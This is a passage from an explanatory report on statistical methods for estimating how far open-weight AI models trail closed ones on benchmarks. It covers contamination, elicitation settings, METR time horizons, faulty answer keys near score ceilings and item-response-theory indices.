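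The comparison needs a closed model of about the same capability as a control, and only the open-weight model's drop beyond the control's counts as evidence of contamination. An analyst can check that the two tests are equally hard by running older models that finished training before the public test was published. Those models should score about the same on both.

Splitting a single test into seen and unseen questions controls for difficulty better, though not perfectly. OpenAI has access to 28 of the original 48 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%), the opposite of what contamination would produce. If the two groups were equally hard, a lead this large on the held-out problems would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, so those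 problems were probably easier for the model. That difference in difficulty could mask moderate contamination, which running a control model on both groups would reveal.

Training can also raise a model's benchmark scores without using any test questions, for example by having it practice on thousands of tasks in the style of SWE-Bench. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) judges that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than closed American ones do, and that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores. New questions in the same style as the benchmark would not reveal gains from such training, but a held-out test of an unfamiliar kind, such as PortBench's translation of whole programs, might.

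The wider evidence fits some mixture of these causes. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found longer lags on the private ones than on the public ones. That difference cannot be attributed to contamination alone unless the private and public tests are equally difficult.

### Drawing out each model's best performance

Testers often treat elicitation as housekeeping, but its effects can be as large as the gaps they want to measure.

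For example, the Z.ai prompt that CAISI used for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests only tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, so GLM-5.2's average of 97.3 on the three contests would have been roughly 87 to 92, with three to five times as many mistakes. The prompt raised the score by 1.1 to 1.7 log-odds units, about as much as Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.2 on the two cyber tests. The likely reason is that the automatic grader could not read some correct answers given without the prompt, since a change in wording would not make the model that much better at mathematics. Near a ceiling, a few grading failures look like a large difference in capability.

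GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro have the same scores on these contests as in CAISI's May evaluation, which suggests that CAISI used Z.ai's prompt only for GLM-5.2. Using the developer's recommended prompt is a reasonable way to be fair, as long as the tester does it for every model.

Token budgets raise a similar issue. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens. An agent rereads the whole record of its work at each step, so the number of tokens it reads grows much faster than the number it writes. CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. It allowed 1 million of these weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified.

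Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 500,000 are new material. CAISI would count 515,000 tokens against the agent's budget. A tester who counted all output and input equally would count 10.2 million, about twenty times as many. Two budgets of "1 million tokens" can therefore allow very different amounts of work.

Whether the same budget is fair to both models depends on the question. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi points out that all of Kimi K3's published scores come from its maximum effort setting, typically with many more tokens than Fable or Sol used in similar tests. If the question is what the model can do for a determined user, the tester should run it and the closed models at maximum effort. If the question is whether the model is a cheap substitute, the tester should compare scores at equal cost. The two settings should not be mixed in one lag estimate,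 because the result would not answer either question.

The software around a model, often called a scaffold, runs the model's commands and feeds back the results. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, chooses a scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks separate from the scored ones. A common scaffold makes the comparison easy to interpret but can lower the score of a model trained to work with different software. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget.

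Scaffolds also improve over time, which can especially distort estimates of lag. If a tester runs a new open-weight model on 2026 software and compares it with a closed model's score from 2025, the open-weight model benefits from a year of better software, and the lag looks too short. Testers can avoid this by rerunning the old closed model on the new software while its developer still offers it.

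Many companies host copies of open-weight models, and the copies do not all behave alike, since hosts may compress a model's parameters to save memory or make mistakes in setting it up. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and running them on its own cloud servers. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version. CAISI checked that the compressed version could reproduce Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026.

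CAISI tested the closed models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safety filters switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right choice for comparing capability, but ordinary customers do not get those versions. A model that anyone can download may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a closed model with a higher score.

### Tests measured in human time

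METR's time horizons are an attempt at a measure with no maximum score. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

The curve is the logistic one from the previous section, with the logarithm of time in place of difficulty:

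chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (ln H − ln t)))

Here H is the agent's time horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, ln is the natural logarithm, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. Under this formula, doubling a task's length would therefore cut a 50% chance of success to about 36%.

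METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure is not how long the agent works, and it does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

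Although the scale has no upper limit, the tasks only go up to a certain length. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% lies beyond them, and the estimate becomes an extrapolation. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. If horizons double every four months, as METR's data suggested, that range covers about 15 months of progress, so the estimate is too imprecise to measure a lag of four or eight months. In May, METR added a notice that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

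When a model is near the limit of what the suite can measure, a few tasks can also change its result a lot. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them hardly changes most models' 50% horizons. But in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing them cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Although the drop would look like contamination from the totals alone, METR traced it to high scores on one group of machine-learning tasks and judged those scores legitimate.

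Longer tasks are hard to make. A METR staff member, replying to the critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, wrote that METR and Epoch AI had built a set of long tasks called MirrorCode, which models partly saturated while it was still in development. METR released a larger suite in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives results from it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

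The new suite also includes work that a program cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. Tasks like this leave plenty of room for scores to rise, but they need expert graders, who are slow and can disagree.

Errors in human completion times matter less for a lag than for a horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the order of the models, and the lag depends on that order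 and on the release dates.

Converting a ratio of horizons into months is riskier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Multiplying the number of doublings by four months would overstate a lag between horizons of 2 and 30 minutes.

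METR has few figures for open-weight models. Its preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous capabilities as frontier models from late 2024. The latest open-weight model in METR's update log, which runs to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?* gave its time horizon as 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about eight and a half months earlier.

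These figures predate DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they do not show how far the 2026 models trail. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Open-weight models also take extra preparation to test, because METR has to find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no copies of METR's private tasks.

### How quickly headroom goes

A new test may have only a short time before scores near its ceiling. Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test measures visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos from three IKEA builds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind.

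The rise from 28% to 80% is 2.3 log-odds units, or 0.23 a month. At a steady pace, a model seven months behind the leader would now score about 44%, a gap of 36 points. Ten months later, the leader would score about 98% and the follower about 89%, so the gap would have shrunk to nine points although the lag was still seven months. If each photo counts as one question, the standard error of that gap is about 4.5 points, so the tester could no longer quite rule out chance.

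Testers can get more from a test like this by running open-weight and closed models on it from the first month, rerunning older closed models before their developers withdraw them, and keeping every model's result on every question. Once scores bunch together at the top, those early results are the only record of how the test separated the models.

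## Correcting for a ceiling when no harder test exists

An analyst sometimes has no harder test to use. A developer may have withdrawn an early closed model, leaving only its score on an old benchmark, or nobody may have written a harder test for the skill yet. The analyst then has to get more information from scores near the ceiling, which requires knowing where the ceiling is.

### Where the real ceiling lies

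Audits from 2025 and 2026 found many wrong answer keys, and many tasks that reject correct work.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined samples of fifteen older benchmarks that many people considered solved. They gave each question to several leading models, read every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the key or removed the question if it was faulty. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks because a perfect score on them is possible. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their introduction gives the share of faulty questions as 5%, but the counts for their sample are 27 of 300, or 9%. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, bad questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. There could be more bad questions, since the researchers did not read those on which every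 model agreed with the key.

Coding benchmarks have more faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these (about 82 tasks). The most common flaw was a test that enforced details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails.

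OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Expert review does not prevent such errors. Mathematicians had vetted FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's June 2026 update corrected 135 of its original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

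If models failed every faulty question, the ceiling would be 100% minus the share of faulty questions. On three of these benchmarks, leading models have scored higher than that:

| Benchmark | Faulty questions | Ceiling if models fail all of them | Score of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27 of 300 | 91% | about 95% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | about 82 of 500 | 84% | 93.9% (Mythos Preview) |
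| SWE-Bench Pro | 200 to 249 of 731 | 66% to 73% | 80.3% |

One reason is that some faults help models. For 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Leaving those tasks out of the count of faulty tasks would raise the ceiling to about 75%, still below 80.3%.

Models may also pass a faulty task from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-Bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the release notes, which named a parameter missing from the task description. A score above the calculated ceiling can therefore indicate contamination.

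For some tests the ceiling is unknown. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected expert questions from many contributors, and outside experts later disputed many of the chemistry and biology answers. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 68% on it. The announcement gives no error rate for the refined set, so some of the remaining 32 points may reflect errors in the answer key rather than room for models to improve.

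### What a 5% error rate does to a comparison

Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 answer keys are wrong and every model fails those 50 questions. If model A answers 99% of the valid questions correctly and model B answers 97%, they will score about 94.1% and 92.2%. The gap between them barely changes, from 2 points to 1.9, but model A appears to make three quarters as many mistakes as model B when it really makes a third as many. In log-odds, model A's lead shrinks from 1.1 to 0.3.

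Wrong answer keys have a smaller effect in the middle of the scale. If the two models answered 70% and 50% of the valid questions correctly, the same wrong keys would shrink the log-odds lead only from 0.85 to 0.79. An error rate that has little effect when a benchmark is new can therefore hide most of a lead as scores approach the ceiling.

### Odds ratios

The simplest correction replaces the gap in points with an odds ratio, which is the stronger model's odds of success divided by the weaker model's:

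odds ratio = (right answers of A / wrong answers of A) ÷ (right answers of B / wrong answers of B)

Its logarithm is the log-odds gap. The odds ratio gives a small difference near the ceiling its proper weight, but it also exposes how little evidence there is. Suppose a closed model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and an open-weight model answers 97. The odds are 99 and 32.3, and the odds ratio is 3.1. The standard error of its logarithm is the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts:

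√(1/99 + 1/1 + 1/97 + 1/3) = 1.16

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way on the logarithmic scale, which means dividing and multiplying the odds ratio by 9.8, for a range of 0.3 to 30. The closed model may therefore have thirty times the open-weight model's odds of success, or only about a third of them. About three quarters of the variance (1 of the 1.35 under the square root) comes from the closed model's single wrong answer.

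More questions would narrow the interval. If the two success rates stayed the same, it would start to exclude a tie at about 415 questions, and at 1,000 questions it would run from 1.5 to 6.3.

The method assumes that every wrong answer is a real failure. If the closed model's one miss was due to an error in the answer key, the model made no mistakes on the valid questions and the odds ratio is infinite. The usual fix is to add half an answer to each of the four counts, which are the right and wrong answers for each model. For scores of 100 and 97 out of 100, adding half an answer gives an odds ratio of 7.2, while adding a tenth gives 32. When the size of the lead depends on an arbitrary constant, an analyst should report only the lower end of the interval.

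### Fitting an upper limit

The logistic curve used so far rises toward 100%. An analyst can add an upper limit, u, to bring the curve into line with a faulty test:

expected score = u / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

As before, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. The same idea is standard at the low end of the scale. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) includes a guessing parameter to account for the chance that even a weak test-taker answers correctly.

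With u fixed, the correction is to divide each score by u. In the example with 50 wrong keys, dividing by 0.95 returns the scores to 99% and 97% and restores the full lead of 1.1 log-odds units.

The correction is very sensitive to the ceiling u. The estimated lead is 0.7 units if u is 0.96 and 1.7 units if u is 0.945. If u is 0.94, model A's score is above the ceiling and the formula gives no answer. An audit of 200 randomly chosen questions would estimate the error rate only to within about three percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to distinguish these cases. An analyst who wants to use this correction needs to audit nearly the whole test.

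Estimating u from the scores themselves is riskier still, because a steep curve with a low limit and a gentler curve with a high limit can fit the same scores almost equally well. If several leading models bunch at 94%, the estimated limit will tend to be close to 94%, which amounts to assuming that those models are nearly perfect. They may instead share a weakness that a later model will overcome, as happened on SWE-Bench Verified. The best score there was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit. Anthropic later reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview, and CAISI measured 89.6% in its own run, although memorization may account for part of the rise.

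### Censored scores

A censored score is one known only to lie beyond some limit. Economists often handle such data with the Tobit model, which James Tobin proposed in 1958 for household spending. It assumes that each test-taker has an underlying score that could go past the limit, L:

underlying score = μ + random error; recorded score = the underlying score or L, whichever is lower

Here μ is the value that a trend or other formula predicts, and the random error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The calculation uses the exact value of any score below the ceiling L. For a score at L, it uses the probability that the underlying score is L or higher, which is Φ((μ − L)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve.

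For example, suppose the best scores on a test are 70, 80, 90, 100 and 100, at intervals of three months. An ordinary straight line fitted to all five rises 2.7 points a month. A Tobit fit rises 3.3 points a month, the same rate as the first three scores, because it treats the last two only as 100 or more. It estimates the final underlying score at about 110.

Nobody can get 110% of the questions right, so that 110% depends on the assumption that the straight line continues past the ceiling. The Tobit model also assumes that scores rise freely until they hit the limit. Benchmark scores flatten gradually as they approach it, so a score of 96% is already compressed, but the model treats it as uncompressed. The model also keeps σ constant, although the random error shrinks near the ceiling.

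The method suits a limit that cuts scores off abruptly. For example, an analyst could enter METR's time horizons above 16 hours, which are unreliable, as "at least 16 hours" and fit the trend on that basis.

The economists Cory Koedel and Julian Betts (2010) tested how much a ceiling distorts comparisons of teachers. They imposed artificial ceilings on students' test scores and recalculated each teacher's value added, the teacher's estimated effect on students' progress. The estimates barely changed over a wide range of ceilings. They changed a lot only when the ceiling came close to that of a minimum-competency test, which most students are expected to pass. Each estimate averages over many students, most of whom are usually well below the ceiling. Comparing two leading models on a saturated benchmark is more like the minimum-competency case, so the finding that most ceilings matter little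 does not carry over.

### Questions on which the models disagree

When two models take the same benchmark, McNemar's test can compare them using only the questions that exactly one of them solved. Let b be the number that only model A solved and c the number that only model B solved. If the models were equally good, either model would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these questions, so the binomial formula gives the chance of a split at least as lopsided as b to c. The ratio b/c estimates the odds ratio between A and B on a typical question.

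A paired comparison has the advantage of ignoring bad questions that both models fail. In the earlier example of a test with 50 wrong keys, if model A misses 10 of the 950 valid questions and model B misses 29, the scores are 94.0% and 92.1%. The ordinary standard error of the gap is 1.1 points, so the 1.9-point gap could be due to chance. In the least favorable case for the paired comparison, the models miss entirely different valid questions and the disagreements split 29 to 10. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than once in 200 tests. If model B misses every question that model A misses, the split is 19 to 0, which two equally good models would produce about four times in a million.

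Even with this method, scores of 99 and 97 out of 100 are too close to show that the closed model is better. If its one miss is also among the open-weight model's three, the questions that only one model got right split 2 to 0 in the closed model's favor. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven half the time. Otherwise the split is 3 to 1, and equally good models would produce one at least that uneven about 63% of the time.

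Even if every disagreement between two models favors the same one, there must be at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. So if a model misses fewer than six valid questions, no other model can score significantly higher, however long the test is.

Paired comparison assumes that bad questions affect both models alike. That assumption fails if one model has memorized faulty answers, because those then count as wins. The remedy is to read the questions on which the models disagree, which in the example are at most 39 of the test's 1,000.

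The analyst also needs each model's result on each question, which few developers publish. Stanford AIMS Lab collects such results for Humanity's Last Exam, covering 19 test-takers and 1,792 questions, but only 39% of the test-taker and question pairs have a result. If the missing results were scattered at random, any two test-takers would both have results on about 270 questions.

Some testers remove the easy questions instead. Artificial Analysis scores models on 40 of the 70 physics questions in CritPt v2, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models would also solve the other 30, their scores on all 70 would be 84% and 69%, a gap of 15 points. The difference is about 11 questions either way, so the shorter test makes the gap easier to see without adding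 evidence. It could also hide part of a gap, because a weaker open-weight model that would fail some of the 30 easy questions no longer loses points for them.

### Requiring success on every attempt

A tester can make the same questions harder by giving credit only when a model answers correctly on every one of several attempts. If attempts are independent and the chance of success on each is p, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. Over ten attempts, a 99% success rate becomes 90.4% and a 97% rate becomes 73.7%, so a gap of 2 points grows to 16.7.

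Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied this to 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On single attempts, the top five models scored between 96% and 98%. When they had to succeed on every attempt across a family, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, widening the spread from 2 points to about 12.

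The formula p^k assumes that a model's failures are random. A model that always fails the same questions would instead get the same score however many attempts the tester requires. Real models fall between these extremes. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested on programming problems mostly got the same results on each run, so repeated attempts would have separated them much less than the formula implies.

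Requiring a model to pass every one of several attempts also compounds grading errors. If a grader rejects 1% of correct answers at random, a flawless model scores 99% on single attempts but 96% when all four attempts must pass.

Strict scoring also measures something slightly different from capability, because two models may be able to solve the same problems while one does so more reliably. The lag in reliability may therefore differ from the lag in capability. An analyst who uses strict scoring has to rerun the old closed models to score them the same way.

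The choice of questions can bias the result too. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of five closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI failed, so the exam probably tests the weak points of closed models more than those of open-weight ones.

### Cost and effort

Two models that solve the same questions may need very different amounts of work. The cost per solved task is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If two models each solve 98 of 100 tasks, but one costs 50 cents an attempt and the other costs 2 dollars, the second costs four times as much per solved task. An analyst can count tokens instead of dollars, since prices also reflect profit margins and competition among the companies that host open-weight models. Token counts are imperfect too, because developers divide text into tokens differently.

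Even on an index with plenty of headroom, which model leads can depend on the cost per task. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04 a task and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27, both at maximum effort. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at $0.98 a task. Opus 5.5 therefore leads by 3 points if cost is ignored but trails by 20 at about a dollar a task.

The drop from 58 to 35 suggests that testers could also regain headroom by giving both models a tight token budget. Scores on an old test would then fall back from the ceiling and spread out. This assumes that the model that does better on a tight budget would also do better on harder problems with a full budget. The assumption is doubtful because some models gain much more than others from extra effort, so a lag measured this way is a lag in efficiency. Between low and maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 20 points on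 the index and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29.

### When both models solve everything

None of these methods works if both models solve every valid question. The likelihood of a capability level is the probability that a model at that level would produce the results on record. Suppose a model solves all 100 valid questions on a test:

| True success rate | Log-odds | Chance of solving all 100 |
|---|---|---|
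| 97% | 3.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99% |

The likelihood of a perfect score rises steeply with the model's success rate, then flattens out. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% is a gain of 2.3 log-odds units, as large as going from 50% to 91%, but it raises the likelihood by only about a tenth. A perfect score therefore shows that the success rate is probably at least 97%, but sets no upper bound. If two models both have perfect scores, the data fit an exact tie or a large lead for either one.

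These corrections all break down when both models answer every question correctly. A paired comparison has no disagreements to count, and in a Tobit fit both models are at the limit. Adding 0.5 to each count of right and wrong answers produces an odds ratio of exactly 1, which looks like a measured tie but comes entirely from the added halves. Statistical software may still print a capability estimate for each model, but the difference between the estimates reflects the software's built-in assumptions, such as how widely capabilities usually vary.

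The dates on which models reached the ceiling can still be used to measure the lag. If a closed model first solved every valid question in January and an open-weight model did so in July, the lag at that level was six months, however far apart the two models are on harder problems. Measuring the gap above that level requires new questions, which can quickly change the measured gap. When Artificial Analysis moved to a harder index in October 2026, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12, though some of that change may come from the different mix of subjects in the new index.

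## Estimating capability with item response theory

Adding easy tests to an average shrinks the gap between two models, as the comparison of GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview showed. Suppose two models score 38% and 62% on a hard test, and 98.2% and 99.3% on an easier one. The gap is 24 points on the hard test but only about 13 when the two tests are averaged, although the same lead in capability explains both results.

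Item response theory (IRT), which estimates capability and difficulty together, avoids this problem. It predicts a near tie on an easy test, so a near tie there does not move its capability estimates for the two models closer together.

### The one-parameter model

The simplest version gives each model one number and each question one number:

chance that model i solves question j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

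θᵢ (theta) is the capability of model i and δⱼ (delta) is the difficulty of question j. This is the logistic curve from the earlier sections, with the slope fixed at 1 and applied to one question instead of a whole test. Only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. A model has a 50% chance on a question at its own level, a 73% chance on a question one unit easier and an 88% chance on a question two units easier. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model, because difficulty is the only thing it estimates about a question, or the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

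In the example above, the two models are one unit apart. The hard test is halfway between them, and the easy test is four units below the weaker one. If luck had swapped their scores on the easy test, the fitted lead would fall only from 1 to about 0.9.

As with Arena's ratings, the scale has no natural zero, so the analyst has to pick a reference point.

### Fitting a small table

Here are invented results for four models on four questions, where 1 means solved:

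| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Solved by | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |

The analyst looks for the capabilities and difficulties that make this table most probable:

1. Start with every number at 0. The formula then gives a 50% chance everywhere, so it predicts two solved questions for every model.
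2. Compare the predictions with the table. Model A solved three, so raise its capability. Model D solved one, so lower its capability. Three models solved question 1, so lower its difficulty, and only one solved question 4, so raise its difficulty.
3. Recalculate the predictions and adjust again, until the predicted totals match the real ones for every row and column.

The process settles at capabilities of 1.3 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1.3 for D. The difficulties are −1.3 for question 1, 0 for questions 2 and 3, and 1.3 for question 4. At these values, model A's chances of solving the four questions are 93%, 78.5%, 78.5% and 50%, which add up to three, the number it solved.

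Four questions are far too few for a reliable estimate. Even if their difficulties were known exactly, model A's standard error would be 1.2 units, so its 95% range would run from −1.1 to 3.7. Estimating capabilities and difficulties together from so few questions also tends to exaggerate the distances between models.

A fifth model that solved all four questions would have no finite capability estimate, because a higher capability would always make its results more probable. Similarly, a question that every model solves has no finite difficulty estimate, because a lower difficulty would always make those results more probable. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Before fitting, they dropped 1,685 questions (8%) on which every general-purpose model gave the same answer, usually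 the right one.

### Adding a slope

The two-parameter model also gives each question a slope, aⱼ:

chance that model i solves question j = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ × (θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A question with a gentle slope separates models poorly, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous or because guessing plays a large part.

In the one-parameter model, AI models that take the same questions and solve the same number get the same capability estimate, which is why B and C tie. Suppose instead that question 2 has a slope of 2, question 3 has a slope of 0.5, and everything else stays the same. Model B, which solved question 2, rises to 0.58, and model C, which solved question 3, falls to −0.58. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that this changes what "capability" means. Under the two-parameter model it is no longer the share of questions a model gets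 right, and readers can easily misinterpret it if the analyst does not say so.

A three-parameter model adds a lower limit to account for lucky guesses, and a four-parameter model also adds the upper limit from the previous section, set separately for each question, to account for wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel use that upper limit to search for wrong keys. For each question, they compare a curve that rises to 100% as capability grows with one that falls to zero. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models are more likely to reject the official answer, which suggests that the answer is wrong. GPT-5.4 weighed the judgments of several strong models and found wrong keys in 95% of the 200 questions that this method ranked as most suspicious. That figure measures agreement between AI systems more than agreement with human experts, but the method is still an easy way to decide which questions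 an expert should read first.

Each added parameter requires more data to estimate. The Stanford AIMS Lab's online textbook on AI measurement reports that the one- and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark results well, although their inventors designed them for people. The two best-known lag estimates each use one of these models.

### CAISI's ratings

CAISI uses the one-parameter model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. The fit treats each task as a test question and each AI model as a student. The May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older benchmarks that link current models to earlier ones.

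CAISI weights the five domains equally, and weights the benchmarks within each domain equally. Without these weights, SWE-Bench Verified, with 489 tasks, would count about sixteen times as much as OTIS AIME, with 30 questions. The weighting makes each OTIS AIME question count far more than each SWE-Bench Verified task.

The last step converts θ to rating points. A difference of 400 points means a tenfold change in the odds, so one unit of θ equals about 174 points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10).

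The one-parameter model uses only total scores, so when all the models take the same tasks, their ratings rise with their weighted average scores. Averaging the nine current benchmarks by domain gives GPT-5.5 83.1%, Opus 4.6 70.7% and V4 Pro 63.1%, the same order as their ratings of 1260, 999 and 800.

Unlike a simple average, the fit accounts for missing results. GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test. Its average over the other four domains is 65.3%, which is higher than V4 Pro's average with ARC-AGI-2 included. Over the same four domains, V4 Pro averages 67.3%. The fit rates V4 Pro higher, at 800 to 749. CAISI gives 95% margins of 28 and 46 points for the two ratings. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the 51-point difference is about 54 points, so the two models are not clearly separated.

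The one-parameter model has a weakness near the ceiling because it penalizes every miss within a benchmark equally, regardless of difficulty. A strong model that misses an easy question because the answer key is wrong loses as much as it would for missing the hardest one. The equal weights enlarge this effect on short tests, where each question counts for more.

The set of domains also changed between evaluations. The 15 benchmarks behind the July assessment of GLM-5.2 cover cyber, software, science and mathematics. They exclude ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which V4 Pro trailed furthest in May. Ratings from the two fits are therefore not directly comparable. To track CAISI's lag estimates over time, an analyst would need to refit all the models on the same set of domains.

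### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. It uses the two-parameter formula to predict the model's score instead of its chance of success on a task. The current version combines 41 benchmarks and estimates each model's capability in five steps:

1. Collect scores from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports.
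2. Admit a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores.
3. Change any score above 99.9% to 99.9%, and any score below 0.1% to 0.1%, because the next step cannot handle exact zeros and ones.
4. Estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together by Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it in the light of the data. The result is thousands of complete sets of values, each of which fits the scores reasonably well.
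5. Rescale each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Report the average as the model's index, with a range that covers the middle 90% of the sets.

Epoch AI moved to this procedure in November 2026. Álvarez and Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change because the procedure gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Two models' errors are related because both depend on the same estimated difficulties, so comparing their separate ranges can mislead. Counting the sets in which one model beats the other accounts for this.

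The two anchor models' scores have no uncertainty, so every other model's uncertainty range describes its position relative to them. This is a growing problem at the frontier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, which is 24 points above the upper anchor, while the anchors are only 20 points apart. If the fit misjudged the distance between the anchors by 5%, Fable 5.2's score would be off by more than a point.

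### From scores to capability

An analyst can reverse the formula to find the capability that a given score implies:

capability = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

Here s is the score as a fraction, and D and a are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. For ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles with colored grids, Epoch AI published a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21:

| Score on ARC-AGI | Implied ECI | Value of one more percentage point |
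|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145.4 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 152.0 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 155.9 | 0.6 |
| 97% | 162.0 | 2.0 |
| 98% | 163.9 | 3.3 |
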